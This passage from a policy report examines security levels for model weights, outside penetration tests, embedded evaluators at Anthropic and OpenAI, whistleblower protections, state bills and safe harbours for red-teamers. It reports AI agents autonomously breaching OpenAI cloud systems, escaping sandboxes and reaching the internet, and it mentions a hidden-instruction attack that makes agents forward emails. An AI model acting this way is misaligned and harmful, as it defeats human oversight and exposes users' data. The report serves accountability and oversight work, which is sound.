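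Companies' public commitments mostly fall around the middle of this scale. The EU's Code describes a thief who closely matches SL3, so OpenAI and Anthropic accepted roughly that standard when they signed it. Anthropic said in 2025 that the stronger security it introduced with Claude Opus 4 was meant to stop criminal groups, but not the most sophisticated states or insiders. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends levels from SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do. The companies chose these targets, and their commitments don't show whether they have met them.

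RAND defined its attackers by how many people and how much money they had, before AI agents could do much of an attacker's work. In July, agents with no human directing the attack found previously unknown flaws at two companies and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon. One criminal with such a model might then be able to do what RAND expected of a team of ten. A developer that claims to meet SL3 should therefore date the claim and state whether the testers used AI agents.

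### What an outside test could verify

A hired team can imitate the attackers in the first three levels fairly directly. Ten testers at $1,500 a day each would cost $900,000 for 60 working days, just within the budget RAND gives attackers at SL3. No commercial firm could reproduce an SL5 operation. For the top two levels, a government's own hackers could help, and testers could start with an advantage such as an employee's account. The rest of the assessment would have to come from inspecting the company's defences.

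As with jailbreaks, one failed attack is weak evidence of security, so tests are mainly useful for finding weaknesses and checking specific claims.

Suppose a company says that no employee can copy the weights alone and that its network limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second. Sending out two terabytes of weights at that speed would take about 23 days. A tester with an ordinary employee's account could try to send out a worthless file of the same size, then record how fast it left and when someone noticed. This would test the company's claims without risking the real weights.

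### Disclosure and the case for secrecy

The public should learn which security level a developer claims for its weights, who tested the claim, when, for how long and with what starting access. It should get the same facts about containment, and the measured time from escape to halt. The regulator and the developer's security staff should get the full findings. The weaknesses should be withheld from the public, at least until the developer has fixed them.

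Companies can reasonably object that secrecy helps protect them. If one developer claimed SL2 and its rivals SL3, thieves would know which company to target first. Naming the testers could also make them targets, because their laptops may hold a list of the company's security weaknesses.

The second risk is manageable, since the testers can keep their records on the developer's premises. The first is more serious, but a level gives little detail. The states most able to steal weights will investigate every leading developer anyway. A criminal gang might learn something useful from the level, but it would still have to find a way in. Rival companies, customers and legislators have no other simple way to tell that a developer is guarding a very dangerous model with weak security.

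OpenAI's own conduct also undermines the case for complete secrecy. It published a technical report on the July breach and later the results of attacks on its containment, apparently because it judged that this would help other defenders more than attackers. By contrast, during the long silence about RubyGems, the maintainers were not told who had attacked them or whether it might happen again.

Secrecy is most defensible just after a developer fails a security test. If testers managed to take a copy of the model's weights, announcing it the next day would be reckless. The developer should tell the regulator at once, and the regulator could delay publication for a fixed period while the developer makes repairs. If the developer still can't meet the security level it claims when that period ends, it should have to publish the lower level it does meet.

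## Evaluators inside the companies and researchers outside them

An outside tester with a customer's account could not have seen OpenAI's agents exchanging messages in May, or the alarm that staff overrode in June. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. The agreements they have since made differ widely in what evaluators can see and publish, and no law requires either company to keep them.

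### What each kind of access adds

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between the kinds of access testers can have. "Black-box" access lets them only send inputs and read outputs, while "white-box" access also lets them study and alter the model itself. "Outside-the-box" access covers material such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

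| Access | What a tester can do with it |
|---|---|
| Customer's account | Measure how often attacks get through the whole system |
| Filters and model separately | Find out which layer stopped an attack and what protection remains if it fails |
| Weights | Compute attacks from the model's internal states, or fine-tune away its refusals |
| Logs | Search real use for rare failures and check whether monitors noticed them |
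| Staff and documents | Learn which tests the developer skipped and which warnings it overlooked |

Suppose 1% of attacks succeed against each of two systems. In the first, a filter stops 99% of attacks and the model answers everything that gets past it. In the second, the filter stops 90% and the model refuses 90% of the rest. A tester with a customer's account would report 1% for both. But if an attacker found a way around the filters, all attacks would succeed against the first system but only 10% against the second.

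Logs help testers find rare events. If a company's agents try to leave their sandbox once in 100,000 runs, a tester who makes 1,000 runs has about a 1% chance of seeing it. A million logged runs should contain about ten cases. The agents in those logs were also doing ordinary work, so they had less reason to suspect a test.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It also argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo stood to benefit from this conclusion because it was hoping to become an embedded evaluator, but OpenAI's own account of the summer supports the conclusion.

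*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out how such access could work. Evaluators would get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, and a developer that refused a request would have to explain why. Evaluators would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. A named senior employee would be accountable for the response, and serious unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government agency.

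They recommend starting with three subjects: how developers monitor their internal agents, how they restrict those agents, and whether their models are aligned (behave as their developers intend). These don't include the filters that stop the public from misusing a model, so embedded evaluators would need to work alongside the jailbreak testers described earlier.

Two early trials show why it helps to arrange access in advance. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They couldn't query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they delegated a lot of the analysis to AI agents,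 which were often unreliable.

Working on the developer's premises also makes it easier to control a dangerous model. OpenAI has disclosed that its models reached the public internet during hacking tests run by two outside organisations. One, the UK AI Security Institute, had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the cyber filters to measure the model's underlying ability. The other, a security company called Irregular, had meant to isolate its tests. Containment rules for developers should therefore apply to outside testers too.

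### The agreements of autumn 2026

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that six METR employees had begun work with employee-like access. They have company computers, office space and nearly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

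A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, each with an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information from the assessors' reports and ask them to delay publication.

| Evaluator | Arrangement | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Risk assessment | No veto, narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports, with redactions and limits on using staff conversations |
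| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments planned | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring | Redactions and delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception | Redactions, nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Continuing collaboration | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

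OpenAI's program doesn't yet match the promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant further requests. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can at least judge how much the limits mattered.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem allowed to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't pre-approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, and that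 it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Apollo's terms for using what OpenAI employees tell it. Apollo can publish the information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since an engineer's casual remark may be wrong. But it also makes it hard to publish an employee's account of a test that left no written record. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

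The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models is more worrying. If Transluce had discovered before the Hugging Face intrusion that the research model mainly responsible for it was dangerous, it could not have published the finding under the present terms. It could have told the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its full findings. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns for nonprofit control of OpenAI, the committee has twice formally asked the company to delay a model and met no resistance.

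Redactions can remove a lot even under Anthropic's more generous terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other companies develop AI faster. That could be a real safety concern, but a company protecting its commercial lead would also want the evidence removed. METR was allowed to say that evidence had been redacted and to describe it in general terms, so readers know they have to take more on trust.

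Payment varies too. Transluce accepts no fee, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. An evaluator that refuses a fee still depends on the developer for access, so it isn't fully independent. If it hopes to do a second, broader assessment, it has a reason to be lenient in the first.

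### Staff who talk to evaluators

Access to employees is of little use if they are afraid to talk. On October 9, after the chief executives' promises and before OpenAI's agreements, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken policies on handling sensitive information.

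The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was handled, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

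Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. A company must be able to dismiss someone who leaks model weights or customer data. But if the rules for talking to an evaluator are unclear, even a justified dismissal will make other employees cautious, especially when the evaluator is investigating their managers.

California's SB 53 offers limited help. It protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers or violations of the law to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to act, but it doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators.

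A law could close this gap by protecting any employee who speaks privately to embedded evaluators about safety, with or without the company's permission. The evaluators would have to keep trade secrets confidential, and a company could still punish an employee for giving the same information to a competitor. The company could also correct errors in a draft report, but it wouldn't control which conversations took place.

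### Bills that would make access compulsory

California may soon consider AB 1, a bill introduced on December 7 that would amend SB 53 (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). It would strengthen whistleblower protections and embed state-assigned evaluators in large frontier developers. Developers would also have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally as well as before releasing them.

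Having the state assign evaluators would be a major change, because developers choose their own auditors in Illinois and their own external evaluators under the EU's Code. An evaluator assigned by the state would have less reason to worry about being replaced after a harsh report.

AB 1 would also cover more companies. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the computing threshold would fall to 10^25 operations, a tenth of the current threshold and the same as the EU's. The strictest duties would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. SB 53's revenue threshold can miss a company that spends heavily on a dangerous model before earning much from it.

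The definition of a reportable incident would expand to include losses of control like those of summer 2026. Developers would have 24 hours to report an incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or make a company disclose information about it.

The bill's supporters include state Attorney General Rob Bonta, whose department is a co-sponsor, and the Assembly Speaker, who is a co-author. Congress could still block it by passing the FRONTIER Act, and Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that the earlier federal draft could also conflict with some of California's proposals.

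Massachusetts could act sooner. On July 24, its Senate passed Section 164 of an economic development bill, which would require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. Large developers would have to hire the evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

*Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) explains that the House passed its version of the bill 148–2, without any rules on frontier AI. Negotiators from both chambers began trying to agree on a text on July 30 and were still negotiating on December 3. If they don't finish by January 5, 2027, the bill lapses.

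Section 164 would require more than the Illinois audit, because evaluators would assess the model as well as the company's compliance. But the developer would hire the evaluators, and some models could be released and withdrawn within four months without being assessed, unless a new release also triggered an assessment. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, calls the proposed safeguards the most stringent of any state.

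Britain has no comparable law. Developers give the AI Security Institute access voluntarily, so they could stop at any time. Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would include independent checks. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI bill, although in September a parliamentary committee had called for one.

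### Researchers without an invitation

Embedded evaluators can't replace outside researchers. METR and Redwood worked inside OpenAI in summer 2026, but outside researchers later linked the RubyGems attack to the company. Because they have no agreement with the company to protect, outside researchers can also choose their own questions and publish the answers.

Outside researchers take a legal risk. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, forbid customers from bypassing its safety measures, which is what a jailbreak test tries to do. A company could close the researcher's account or threaten to sue. Even if it never does, the possibility may deter people who have no employer or lawyers to support them.

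*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks developers for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company wouldn't sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it wouldn't suspend their accounts for doing this testing. The paper suggests letting trusted outside bodies approve researchers, or creating an independent appeal against suspensions, so that a company can't exclude its critics.

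Developers could reasonably object that criminals would call themselves researchers. Requiring researchers to register before testing would help, as would rules against keeping dangerous answers or taking other people's data. A safe harbour wouldn't excuse someone who used a jailbreak to attack a hospital. Developers could also still stop a harmful session, provided that the researcher could get the account back afterwards.

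Bug bounties offer researchers permission to test and money, but the developer decides which findings qualify. Anthropic's public challenge paid for complete success on its own set of chemistry questions. A researcher who found that the same model leaked users' emails would have needed another way to report it. A bounty also covers only one company's models, but attacks often work on models from several companies, as the 2026 agent competition showed.

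*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for reporting flaws across companies. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would accept reports on a broad range of flaws and protect the people who send them. A coordination centre would pass each report to every developer whose models might be affected.

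Suppose a student finds a hidden instruction that makes three companies' agents forward private emails. At present, the student might have to find three reporting channels, accept three sets of terms and persuade each company separately. A coordination centre could check a single report, warn all three companies and set a common deadline for publication. It could also warn a fourth company whose product the student had not tested.

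Adoption has been uneven. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended safe harbours for outside evaluators in June 2025, but SB 53 didn't create one. The EU's Code protects approved evaluators only at companies that signed it. The severity scales that the Frontier Model Forum and Anthropic have proposed would help a coordination centre decide what to handle first. But AI Frontiers still described jailbreak disclosure as "broken" after the dispute over Fable 5.

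### Capture, scarcity and secrets

Some critics doubt that embedded evaluators will stay independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledges the ties, and it works in the same research centre as some AI companies' employees. Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the examiners regulators station in banks, but those examiners have government authority.

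METR has shown that it will publicly disagree with a company that hosts it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. One disagreement doesn't show whether METR would publish something that threatened a major release. It would help if the state assigned evaluators to developers, barred them from owning the developer's shares, and made them wait before taking a job there. Rotating evaluators regularly would stop one team from becoming too comfortable with a developer.

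Qualified people are scarce, but the first programs would need only 24 if each of the four companies in FAR.AI's comparison had a team of six. The teams would also need specialists in biology, hacking and physical security, whom the companies could share. Money seems less of an obstacle than it was, since METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, stressed that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A team with excellent access could still produce a weak report if nobody else could repeat its work.

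Developers also worry about leaks. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models in the first and probed its systems in the second, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, limiting what they can take off the premises and keeping them away from unrelated work. A developer can enforce these precautions in its own offices, so they are a good reason to have evaluators work there rather than exclude them.

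Fear of leaks doesn't justify letting a company decide alone what the public may read. Charnock and colleagues recommend a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether the redactions affect the conclusions. A regulator with the full version of METR's October assessment could also have checked whether all the evidence Anthropic removed would have helped a rival.
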